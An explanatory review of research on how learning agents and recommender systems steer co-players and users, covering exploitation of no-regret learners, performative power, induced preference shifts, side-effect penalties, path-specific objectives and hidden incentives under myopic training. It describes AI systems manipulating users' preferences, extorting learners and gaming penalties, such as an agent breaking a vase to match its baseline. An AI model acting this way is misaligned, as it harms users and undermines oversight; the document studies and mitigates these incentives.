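| **Agent plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
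| **Agent plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The agent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the agent commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, which gives the agent −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than zero against any reply. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

The agent does better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. Suppose the game has 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far, which is close to what a mean-based learner does. Each total below is what the learner would have earned by playing that action from the start.

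| Rounds | Agent plays | Learner plays | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

The agent averages 0.9 per round, and this average approaches 1 as the small payoff shrinks. Mid is the learner's best reply throughout the second half, but because Mid did poorly in the first half, its cumulative record doesn't show this until the game is over.

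The learner earns zero in total, and no single action would have earned more, so its ordinary regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because Mid would have earned 1 point in each of the 450 rounds in which it played Right. A no-swap-regret learner avoids this trap because it keeps a separate record for each action it takes, as Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. When it switches to Right, it starts a fresh record in which Mid immediately looks better.

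An agent can predict a mean-based learner's next move from the total payoff each of the learner's actions would have earned so far, so the agent's task is to steer those totals along the path most profitable to itself. Deng and colleagues left open whether that path can be computed and, if so, how.

A ceiling on the agent's payoff is easier to find. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) considers all joint patterns of play that leave the learner with no regret, and finds the one that gives the agent the highest payoff. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. In the long run, no agent can get more than this payoff against a no-regret learner, and every game has some no-regret algorithm against which an agent can reach it. In the game above, the ceiling is about 1.05 per round, not far above the 0.9 from the two-phase plan.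 In some other games, no agent can reach the ceiling against a mean-based learner.

### Manipulability

Hartline calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, an agent can beat the Stackelberg value by a margin that doesn't vanish over time. Mean-based algorithms are manipulable, but no-swap-regret algorithms are not. In games with private information or several stages, a learner needs a stronger guarantee than no swap regret to avoid manipulation.

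Because the definition concerns the long run, an agent may still earn a large surplus for a long time. In one of Hartline's examples, switching from Left to Right gains the learner a tiny amount but loses the agent a whole point. If the learner's gain is 0.01, it can play Left half the time with an average regret of 0.005, which earns the agent 0.5 per round above the Stackelberg value. The surplus disappears only as the learner's regret falls well below 0.01.

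The definition also leaves out steering that raises the agent's payoff no higher than the Stackelberg value. Every no-regret learner can be steered this far, so counting it wouldn't help tell no-regret algorithms apart. But such steering can greatly change what the learner does. In the reciprocity example, an agent that switches from constant defection to extortion turns a full defector into a full cooperator and raises its own payoff from −2 to almost −0.5. The agent has the largest possible update influence, even though its surplus over the Stackelberg value is zero. A proof that an algorithm isn't manipulable therefore doesn't rule out extortion.

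Agents often have a reason to steer in this way. Brown and colleagues considered two no-swap-regret learners playing each other. In almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (a pair of fixed actions where neither player gains by deviating alone), at least one learner could earn substantially more by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. Matching pennies is an exception.

An agent's behaviour may not show whether it is steering on purpose. In Hartline's example, one seller commits to a high price, its competitors respond by charging more, and all of them earn more. An observer can't distinguish this seller from one that charges a high price out of ignorance.

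### When the agent doesn't know the learner's payoffs

These results assume that the agent knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an agent could discover them during play and still reach the Stackelberg value. They proved that no method works against every no-regret learner, even when the agent has narrowed the payoffs down to two possibilities. For any method, some no-regret learner will keep the agent below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two cases. The agent could steer the learner in both cases if it knew which payoffs were correct, so the obstacle is discovering the payoffs.

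The agent can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates. In Zhang and colleagues' approach, the agent spends a small share of the rounds estimating the learner's payoffs, then commits to a strategy that leaves a margin for error. They show that this works against two-action learners that always move towards a better reply to the agent's last strategy. It also works against learners that use mirror ascent, if the agent knows the step sizes and the form of the update.

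The reciprocity example shows how this can work with two actions. An agent that doesn't know the threshold of one half can set b to zero, try a value of a, and watch whether p rises or falls. Each batch halves the range in which the threshold could lie, so seven batches locate it to within 0.01. The agent can then set a just above it.

Brown and colleagues had earlier described a way to find the Stackelberg strategy against any no-regret learner, although doing so may take exponentially many rounds. This seems to conflict with the impossibility result, but Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier work as covering narrower classes of learners, such as those whose regret stays low throughout the game.

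The type of learner also affects how long the search takes. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the number of rounds needed grows polynomially with the number of actions against any no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially against a mean-based one. So a mean-based learner can be harder to steer when the agent has to discover the learner's payoffs, even though it can be easier to exploit when the agent already knows them.

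### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure that requires no regret guarantee and no knowledge of anyone's payoffs. A firm's performative power is the largest average change it could cause in its participants:

performative power = maximum over the firm's actions of the average expected distance between a participant's current data and their data under that action

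The researcher has to choose the participants, the data to record about them, a distance between data points, and the set of actions to consider. For a video platform, the participants could be viewers, with the data recording how long each spends watching a certain genre, or the people who make the videos, with the data describing what they produce. These choices give different figures for the same firm.

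The result also depends on what the firm is doing now, because that is the baseline. In the reciprocity example, suppose that p is 0.5, the data point is p after one more batch, and the agent can choose any a and b. If the agent currently flips coins, p will fall to 0.45. Tit-for-tat would bring p to 0.55 instead, and the perverse policy from the first section would bring it to 0.35. Each differs from the baseline by 0.1, so the agent's power is 0.1. If the agent currently plays tit-for-tat, the baseline is 0.55 and switching to the perverse policy would lower p by 0.2, so the agent's power is 0.2.

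A firm's power also depends on participants' alternatives. Hardt and colleagues analysed a model in which people can change their data, at some cost, to get a favourable decision such as a high ranking. If the decision is worth 10 to them and their best alternative is worth 7, they will accept a cost of at most 3 to change their data, which limits how far the firm can move them. A firm that can tailor its rule to each person has the most power. In a simple version with two interchangeable firms, competition reduces each firm's power to zero, at least if one counts only actions that don't lose the firm money.

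Hardt and colleagues suggest using high power to flag markets for investigation, and say that a claim of harm needs further argument.

### Learning about a population or steering it

A firm that predicts people's behaviour can improve its accuracy in two ways. It can learn more about how people behave now, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues separate these by splitting the error of a new model:

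error after deployment = error on current data + change in error caused by the shift in the data

Suppose 60% of the viewing on a platform is comedy. A model that always predicts comedy is wrong 40% of the time. If the platform deploys this model and features comedy everywhere, raising comedy's share to 90%, the model will be wrong 10% of the time. Its error on the original data is still 40%, so the whole improvement of 30 percentage points comes from steering.

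Ordinary machine learning reduces only the error on current data. A firm that also considers its effect on people can do better, but Hardt and colleagues prove that the extra gain is at most four times the firm's performative power, multiplied by a constant for how sharply the error can change with the data. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing from steering. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare such a firm to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. They also note that the firm's best model is the leader's strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the firm commits to a model and the population responds.

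Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the actual gain may be smaller than the bound. A firm may be able to change people's behaviour a great deal without making it any easier to predict. Similarly, LOLA's shaping term can be zero for an agent that has plenty of influence but nothing to gain from using it.

### Display position as a natural experiment

Measuring performative power directly would require trying every action the firm could take. But the effect of any single action gives a lower bound, and researchers can sometimes estimate such an effect without the firm's cooperation. Hardt and colleagues propose doing this using the order in which a platform displays its content.

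The example comes from a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. A search engine assigns display slots to adverts by score. Two adverts with almost equal scores can end up in different slots, so comparing clicks just above and just below the cut-off isolates the effect of position. Moving from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, or 21% of the second slot's average click rate of 0.023.

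To get from this estimate to performative power, Hardt and colleagues consider a small change in the scores that swaps the top two items for everyone. The firm could make this change, so its performative power must be at least 0.0048, assuming that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person clicks.

The advertising figure measures how people respond to the page in front of them, which is action influence. A firm could have a large effect on clicks without changing anyone's habits or preferences. To measure update influence, a researcher would have to record what people do later, when they all see the same page.

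### Which limits can normalise an observed influence

Dividing an agent's observed influence by the largest influence it could have had gives the fraction of its capacity that it used. Both figures must be for the same learner, baseline, period and distance measure.

Performative power can meet these conditions if the data describe the learner's policy after it has updated. In the reciprocity example, with coin flips as the baseline, the agent's power over one batch is 0.1. Switching to the equalizer changes p by 0.05, or 50% of that power, and switching to tit-for-tat changes it by 0.1, or 100%. The perverse policy also scores 100%, because the measure includes how far p moves but not in which direction. If the researcher has only a lower bound on power, as with display position, the percentage may be too high.

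An agent's gain from steering can be expressed as a percentage of the gain available at the Stackelberg value, but this percentage does not measure the agent's influence on the learner. The agent scores −2 under mutual defection, and the Stackelberg value is 1.5 points higher. Tit-for-tat eventually gains 1 of those 1.5 points, or 67%, and extortion gains nearly 100%, although both strategies turn the learner into a full cooperator. Against a mean-based learner, the percentage can exceed 100%. Using Brown and colleagues' ceiling instead of the Stackelberg value prevents this in the long run for any no-regret learner, but the percentage will be too low where no agent can reach the ceiling.

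Manipulability, the surplus it is based on, and regret can't serve as denominators. Manipulability is a yes-or-no property of an algorithm across all games. The surplus is zero for any no-regret learner with two actions, however far an agent can move that learner. Regret can also be zero for a learner that has been moved, as in the three-action game, where the agent earned 900 points by leading the learner from Left to Right.

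## Measuring influence against natural drift

A learner may change even if nobody steers it. In the reciprocity example, the learner changes only in response to its partner, but the users of a recommender system, a program that chooses which items a platform shows, also change for many other reasons. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people's preferences vary with age, hunger and scarcity, and that even asking about a preference can alter it. A researcher who only compared users' tastes before and after a year of recommendations would count this ordinary change as the recommender's influence.

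To separate a recommender's influence from natural drift, a researcher has to estimate how users would have changed without the recommender. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this comparison to define influence. A system influences a person's preferences if the probabilities of the paths those preferences might take differ from what they would be under an inaction policy, which never does anything. This definition gives only a yes-or-no answer, and nearly every recommender would count as having influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had earlier proposed a way to measure the size of the difference. They define an induced preference shift as the change in users' preferences that a given recommender would cause.

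### A model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues tested their measure on simulated users, because nobody can observe the true preferences of real ones. In the simulation, every item and every user's preference is a direction on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 when they match and −1 when they are opposite. Each round has four steps:

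1. The recommender shows the user a mix of items.
2. The user picks one, most likely an item that is common in the mix or close to their preference.
3. The user comes to expect more of whatever was most common in the mix.
4. The user adopts a new preference, favouring those that would make the expected items more engaging.

A recommender can therefore change what users like by changing what they expect to see. It also has an incentive to do so, because users whose preferences are near 80° or 270° choose less randomly, which makes them easier to engage. The simulated users started at around 130°.

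### Natural shifts and the distance from them

The measure compares the preferences users develop to those they would develop under a "safe shift", a course of change that the designer trusts not to be especially harmful. The crudest safe shift is no change at all. Carroll and colleagues also propose the natural shift. Ideally, this is how preferences would evolve in people who could see all the available content and had time to consider it. No such people exist, so the researchers substitute users of a random recommender, which shows a mix of items that matches the whole catalogue. It still exposes people to content, but it doesn't choose items to achieve a goal.

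A platform would want these estimates before it deploys a new recommender. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories, recorded under other recommenders, to infer users' preferences from what they saw and chose. The network can then simulate the same users with a random recommender or a new one. This method requires an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, but not for how preferences change.

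The distance from a safe shift is

total over all rounds of (engagement with the chosen items under actual preferences − engagement with the same items under safe preferences)

Suppose a recommender has moved a user to 270°, and the user picks an item at 270°, which gives an engagement of 1. If the same user would have drifted to 80° with a random recommender, the engagement for that item would have been −0.98, so this round adds 1.98 to the distance.

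But if the user had picked an item at 175°, halfway between the two preferences, it would have scored −0.09 under either one, so the round would add nothing to the measure even though the preferences are just as far apart. The measure therefore depends on both what the recommender gets users to choose and how far it has shifted their preferences. To measure update influence alone, one would compare the preferences directly, and Carroll and colleagues say that other distances could replace theirs.

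### What the simulated recommenders did

Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic recommender, which counted only immediate engagement, and a long-horizon one, which also counted later engagement with a discount factor of 0.99. They then trained a version of each with a penalty for distance from both safe shifts. With this distance, the penalty amounts to a bonus for choices that would also have engaged the user under their initial preferences and under their natural ones. All three engagement scores had equal weight.

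The table gives total engagement per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. The last column is the first score minus the third.

| Recommender | Engagement under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Distance from natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
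| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and moved users furthest from their natural shift. It gathered them in one region of the circle, while users of the random recommender stayed more spread out and drifted towards the opposite region. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less strongly.

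The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's distance from 8.58 to 0.71. Carroll and colleagues say it lowered engagement slightly, but the drop is about 30%, which leaves engagement below even that of the unpenalised myopic recommender. The penalised recommender's distance from users' initial preferences is −0.93, because the items users chose would have suited their initial preferences better than their final ones. A true distance can't be negative, so this figure shouldn't be read as an amount of change.

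To judge the recommenders overall, Carroll and colleagues add the three engagement scores. The penalised long-horizon recommender scores highest, at 16.05, and the unpenalised one lowest, at 6.33. But they trained the penalised recommender to maximise this sum, so its high score mainly shows that the training worked.

The figures above rely on the simulation's true preference dynamics, which a real platform wouldn't have. Using the learned model instead kept the long-horizon recommenders in the same order but changed their estimated distances from the natural shift. The unpenalised recommender's distance was 3.53, less than half the true figure, and the penalised one's was 1.54, about twice the true figure. Such rough estimates might be good enough to choose between two recommenders, but not to state how much influence either one has.

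Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users' preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the measure can detect steering, but not how often real recommenders steer their users.

### What a baseline penalises by mistake

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their own baseline, which is that any list of safe shifts will probably be incomplete. Someone who comes to love opera through well-chosen recommendations might never have done so with random ones. The measure counts this as a departure from the natural shift, just as it would count a drift into extremism. A penalty based on the measure will therefore discourage some harmless or welcome changes along with the harmful ones. The researchers accept this for the sake of caution, and suggest that a large distance should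 prompt further investigation.

The baseline can also be too lenient, because natural change isn't always good. As Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out, a designer who uses the natural course of someone's preferences as the standard gives up on helping that person do better. That would be a serious loss for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. They also examined a strict version of the standard, which forbids any departure from the natural course. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under it was to do nothing.

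Other baselines create bad incentives of their own. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that pay a penalty for changing their environment. They compared three baselines:

- **The starting state.** The agent pays for every difference from how things were at the start, even if it didn't cause them. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent takes the dish off the belt, because a person eating it would be an irreversible change.
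- **Inaction from the start.** The agent pays for differences from a world in which it never acted. In another test, it earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent.
- **Inaction for one step.** The agent pays for the difference its latest action made, so it has no reason to undo earlier ones. But this misses delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on the belt, unless one also predicts what happens later in both cases.

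An agent with a learning co-player could run into the same problems. If the agent is penalized for any change in the learner, it has a reason to stop the learner from improving on its own. If it is penalized for differences from what the learner would have become without it, it might teach the learner to cooperate, collect the benefits, and then teach it to defect again. The one-step version avoids this but could miss most of the influence, since a lesson may take many batches to have its full effect.

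### An objective that leaves steering out

A penalty applies to any departure from the baseline, whatever the agent's reason for it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try instead to remove the agent's incentive to steer. Their method applies to what they call delicate state, a part of the environment, such as a person's political beliefs, where a good reward is hard to write and deliberate interference can easily do harm.

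The method relies on the idea of a control incentive, which an agent can have over something if its action affects that thing and that thing affects the agent's reward. For example, a recommender rewarded for clicks can have a control incentive over users' preferences, because its recommendations affect their preferences and their preferences affect what they click. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) considers how to remove this incentive by rewarding predicted clicks instead. The prediction must leave out any effect of the recommendations on users' preferences, or the incentive returns.

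Farquhar and colleagues generalise this as a path-specific objective. The designer marks the delicate state, predicts how it would evolve under some default behaviour, and scores each of the agent's possible actions as follows:

score = expected return if the agent takes this action but the delicate state evolves as it would have by default

The score uses the same predicted values of the delicate state whichever action the agent takes, so the agent gets no credit for what it achieves by changing that state, but still gets credit for its other effects. *Human Control* (2023) describes an older proposal, causal indifference, as a special case of this approach. Under causal indifference, the agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction, but its objective excludes any effect it might have on whether it receives the instruction.

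The prediction is called the natural distribution, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate it:

- **Policy baseline.** The designer picks a default policy that seems trustworthy and simulates what would happen to the delicate state under it. This is the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- **State baseline.** The designer uses a rule for how the state usually changes from one step to the next, without modelling the behaviour behind it.
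- **Fixed state.** The designer records the current or initial state and assumes that it stays the same, which is reasonable if the state tends to change little.

If the designer instead uses the state that the agent's own behaviour leads to, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning. Experiments alone also can't generally determine the effects over more than one time step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

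#### A person on the path

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had an agent try to reach an ice cream before it melted. A long route earned a reward of 1. A short route earned 10, but a person blocked it, and the agent could push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person and collected the 10. When the person's position was marked as delicate and fixed at its current value, the agent expected no benefit from pushing and took the long route.

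The researchers then made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. After doing so, it took the short route. The objective removes the agent's incentive to cause the change but still lets it benefit afterwards. Benefiting from a change in a co-player therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent had an incentive to cause it.

#### A recommender that still causes drift

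The second experiment used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked became more loyal and so came back more often. The recommenders learned to predict clicks, and at intervals the program replaced the worst of them with copies of the best. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but allowed recommenders to try to increase loyalty, since they can earn it by providing a good service.

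They applied the path-specific objective to the score that decided which recommenders to copy. For the policy baseline, they calculated preferences under random recommendations. For the state baseline, they assumed that each type of user grew slightly fonder of its favourite article at every step. For the fixed state, they used the initial preferences. Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and loyalty changed at about the same rate as before.

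Preferences still drifted. Even recommenders that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they kept showing people topics they already liked. The difference in drift between the ordinary recommender and the path-specific ones is therefore a better estimate of the incentive's effect than the total drift.

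### Removing an incentive does not prevent the effect

Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained in this way may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect. Their method makes an agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. In their example, a recommender that isn't trained to change a user's beliefs would still show the user radicalising content if that happened to be the user's favourite. They consider stability an open problem because good outcomes can't prove it, even though a single bad one can disprove it.

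The reciprocity example is unstable in this sense. Suppose a designer marks the learner's probability of cooperating, p, as delicate. The agent's payoff is −2 + 2p − b − p(a − b), where a and b are its probabilities of cooperating after the learner cooperates and after it defects. If p follows a path that doesn't depend on a or b, cooperating only lowers the agent's payoff, so its best policy is to always defect, whichever of the three methods the designer used to predict p.

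Constant defection then turns the learner into a full defector. With tit-for-tat as the baseline, this is the largest possible update influence, even though the agent's objective gives it no credit for influence. The agent's only reason to cooperate was its effect on the learner. The objective removes that reason, and both players end up with −2 per round.

To prevent the change instead, the designer could heavily penalize any movement in p. The agent would then have to hold the learner in place, and it would lose the least reward by setting a = 0.5 and b = 0, which makes the learner's gradient zero. In the first batch this earns the agent −1.25 per round, compared with −1 for constant defection. The learner stays the same only because the agent keeps adjusting its replies to what the learner does. This resembles the agent that took the sushi off the belt. The size of the change therefore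 doesn't show whether an agent is controlling its co-player, because an agent may work hard to keep the change at zero, or have no incentive to control a learner that changes a lot.

A path-specific objective may also leave some incentives in place. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that it is often unclear which variables belong in a causal diagram. If a designer marks a co-player's weights as delicate but overlooks the memory it carries between episodes, the agent still has a reason to influence that memory. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* adds that an incentive to control one variable may lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another. In the recommender simulation, for instance, an agent could build loyalty by showing people their favourite topics, which would also strengthen their existing preferences.

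### Choosing a baseline for a co-player

Measuring influence on a co-player that learns requires a baseline, just as it does for a user whose tastes drift. Researchers could compare the agent under test with a random partner, a frozen partner, no partner, or a partner typical of those the learner would otherwise meet. For the reciprocity example, the table shows how far two fixed policies move the learner from p = 0.5 in one batch, relative to each baseline.

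| Baseline | Learner's p with the baseline | Influence of tit-for-tat | Influence of constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random partner (coin flips) | 0.45 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Frozen copy of the same agent | Same as with the agent | 0 | 0 |
| No partner | 0.50 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Typical partner among constant defectors | 0.45 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Typical partner among tit-for-tat players | 0.55 | 0 | −0.10 |

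A random partner corresponds to the random recommender. Under this baseline, a partner steers the learner if it teaches the learner more, or less, than a random partner would. Constant defection then looks harmless, because a partner that chooses at random teaches the learner to defect just as fast. In a task that needs two agents, such as carrying a heavy object, a random partner might teach the learner that helping is pointless. Any competent partner would then appear to be steering the learner.

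In the frozen-partner baseline, the researcher freezes the agent's policy and keeps everything else the same, so only influence that depends on changes in that policy counts as steering. Lee and colleagues used this baseline in their replay. But any agent with a fixed policy, including tit-for-tat, scores zero, however much it changes the learner. Freezing the learner instead is equivalent to using users' initial preferences as the baseline, and it counts everything the learner learns as steering.

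Comparing a run with the agent to a run without it captures every effect of the agent's presence. In a two-player game, removing the agent leaves the learner with nothing to learn from, so p doesn't change. In a larger game such as Harvest, removing an agent also leaves more apples for the others, so the learner might behave differently because it has less competition, even though no one tried to influence it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say what inaction would mean in practice, and recommend particular caution about influence in those cases.

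Using a typical partner as the baseline shows what the learner would probably have learned without this agent. This is the most useful comparison for most purposes, but its result depends on the population. Among constant defectors, tit-for-tat counts as steering and defection doesn't, while among tit-for-tat players the reverse is true. If every agent in a population exploits learners in the same way, this baseline won't reveal it, so it helps to report a second one, such as a random partner. The typical partner should also be about as skilled as the agent under test, because otherwise the comparison may pick up a difference in skill. Khan and colleagues used a fixed expert to check for this problem in the Coin Game.

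## Myopic learners that change their own future data

A path-specific objective removes the incentive to steer by changing what an agent gets credit for. A simpler idea is to keep the reward and make the learner myopic, so that it optimises only its immediate reward. An action that lowers reward now but raises it later, once a user or co-player has changed, then counts only as a loss. *MONA* (2025) uses myopic training to stop agents from gaming their rewards over several steps. David Lindner, who worked on the method, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that an agent could still misbehave within a single step, but would have no incentive to set up a plan in one step and collect the reward in a later one.

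Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners meant to be myopic ignore their effect on the future. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data an algorithm receives, caused by its own behaviour. For example, a recommender that drives away users with unusual tastes shifts its own data, and its predictions get more accurate because the remaining users are easier to predict. The first snow also shifts the data of a crash predictor trained in summer, but the predictor didn't cause that shift. Auto-induced shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

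### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three claims about an incentive:

- It is present if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

The recommender has an incentive to drive users away whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. A myopic training method may hide this incentive, because it never connects a recommendation with the later change in the user base. But the incentive remains, and changing the training method can reveal it even if the reward stays the same.

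A learner may not pursue an incentive even when it is revealed, perhaps because the learner is too small, has trained too briefly or was unlucky. So good behaviour in a complicated environment is weak evidence that an incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

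### The prediction test

In the supervised-learning test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for the current step is always zero for both. The second number has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's last prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly zero.

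A learner can therefore make its future task easier by giving a worse answer now. If σ² is 1, the average errors are:

| Predictions at every step | Error on first number | Error on second number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and just above 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the shifted prediction is worse at learning by 0.25 and better at steering by 1. Ordinary retraining shouldn't produce it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes a performatively stable model, which is best for the data it brings about, from a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest error when its effect on the data is included. Predicting zero for both numbers is stable, since retraining on the resulting data gives zero again. A prediction just above 0.5 can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, but retraining would return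 it to zero. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a past self

In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't see. Its rewards are:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
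| **Agent cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

These are the payoffs of the first section, halved and raised by half a point. The environment plays tit-for-tat, always repeating the agent's last move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so an agent that weights the next reward more than half as much as the current one should cooperate. Steady cooperation yields 0 per step, and steady defection yields −0.5.

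The agent under test has a discount factor of 0, so it should defect. It fails if it cooperates more often than it defects. The learner in the reciprocity example would fail because it learns from its average payoff over a long batch, which includes what it earns from replies to its cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues gave the agent a policy with a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. They trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

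### Adding population-based training

Learners trained by these plain methods passed both tests, almost without exception. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and repeats three steps at a fixed interval:

1. Score every learner.
2. Overwrite the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters.
3. Randomly adjust settings such as the learning rate.

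Engineers use this method to tune settings during training. In the unit tests, the score was only the loss or reward from the last step of the interval, so nothing in it explicitly favoured long-term performance. Large populations with short intervals still often failed both tests. In the dilemma test, Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

They had expected both patterns. A shorter interval means more rounds of copying, which give selection more chances to outweigh what each learner picks up from its own rewards. A larger population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative agents, which selection can then spread. The second pattern makes small-scale testing risky, since a training method that passes with ten learners might fail with a thousand.

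### Selection over a longer horizon

Krueger and colleagues suggest two ways the excluded incentive returns, and ran a separate control experiment for each. In one, the outer process, which compares or adjusts learners, responds to performance over a longer period than the learners do.

To isolate this effect, one experiment replaced population-based training with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE and maximised the agent's total reward over the last T steps. The inner learner was still fully myopic. Non-myopic cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

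The rewards explain why the interval length T matters. Relative to an agent that starts from the same state and defects for the whole interval, an agent that always cooperates loses 0.5 in each of the T steps and gains 1 in every step after the first. The difference in their totals is T/2 − 1, which is −0.5 when T is 1, 0 when T is 2, and 4 when T is 10. Setting the discount to zero in the inner loop therefore makes only that loop myopic, and any process that selects among the agents it produces by accumulated reward can bring back the long-term incentive.

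### Correlation between the present action and the past state

Population-based training produced cooperation even when the interval was a single step, which a longer horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues' other explanation is that an agent's current policy is correlated with the state it finds itself in. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is probably receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Selection therefore favors cooperators, even though their present action didn't cause the benefit.

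They illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate, one of which suddenly switches to defection. The agents learn nothing on their own, and after each step the best performer replaces the worst. The paper follows the agents for two steps and says that the cycle then repeats. Continuing by the same rules, with ties broken as shown, gives this:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Replacement |
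|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A defector replaces a defector |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces a cooperator |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |

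After one more step, in which agent 2 bears the consequences of its last defection, all five agents are cooperating at 0 again. A defector does well for one step and then does worse in the state it has created, so defection stops before it can spread.

#### Q-learning without a future

The control experiment for correlation used a single agent, with no population and no outer loop. The agent learned by Q-learning with a discount of 0, keeping a running average of the reward that followed each action. It took the action with the higher average 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise.

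If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its previous action mostly sees two of the four cells in the reward table, −0.5 for defecting after defection and 0 for cooperating after cooperation, so cooperation looks better to it.

In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in the main text, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Of 30 runs, 10 failed the test in this way. The cooperation persisted when some runs were extended to 50,000 steps, compared with 3,000 in the main experiment, though nobody has proved that it lasts forever.

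The failures occurred when the researchers set the initial state to cooperation and gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting after defection, for a reward of −0.5. Without a similarly favourable start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that zero discounting doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but the failure rate of one in three doesn't indicate how often Q-learning would fail in ordinary use.

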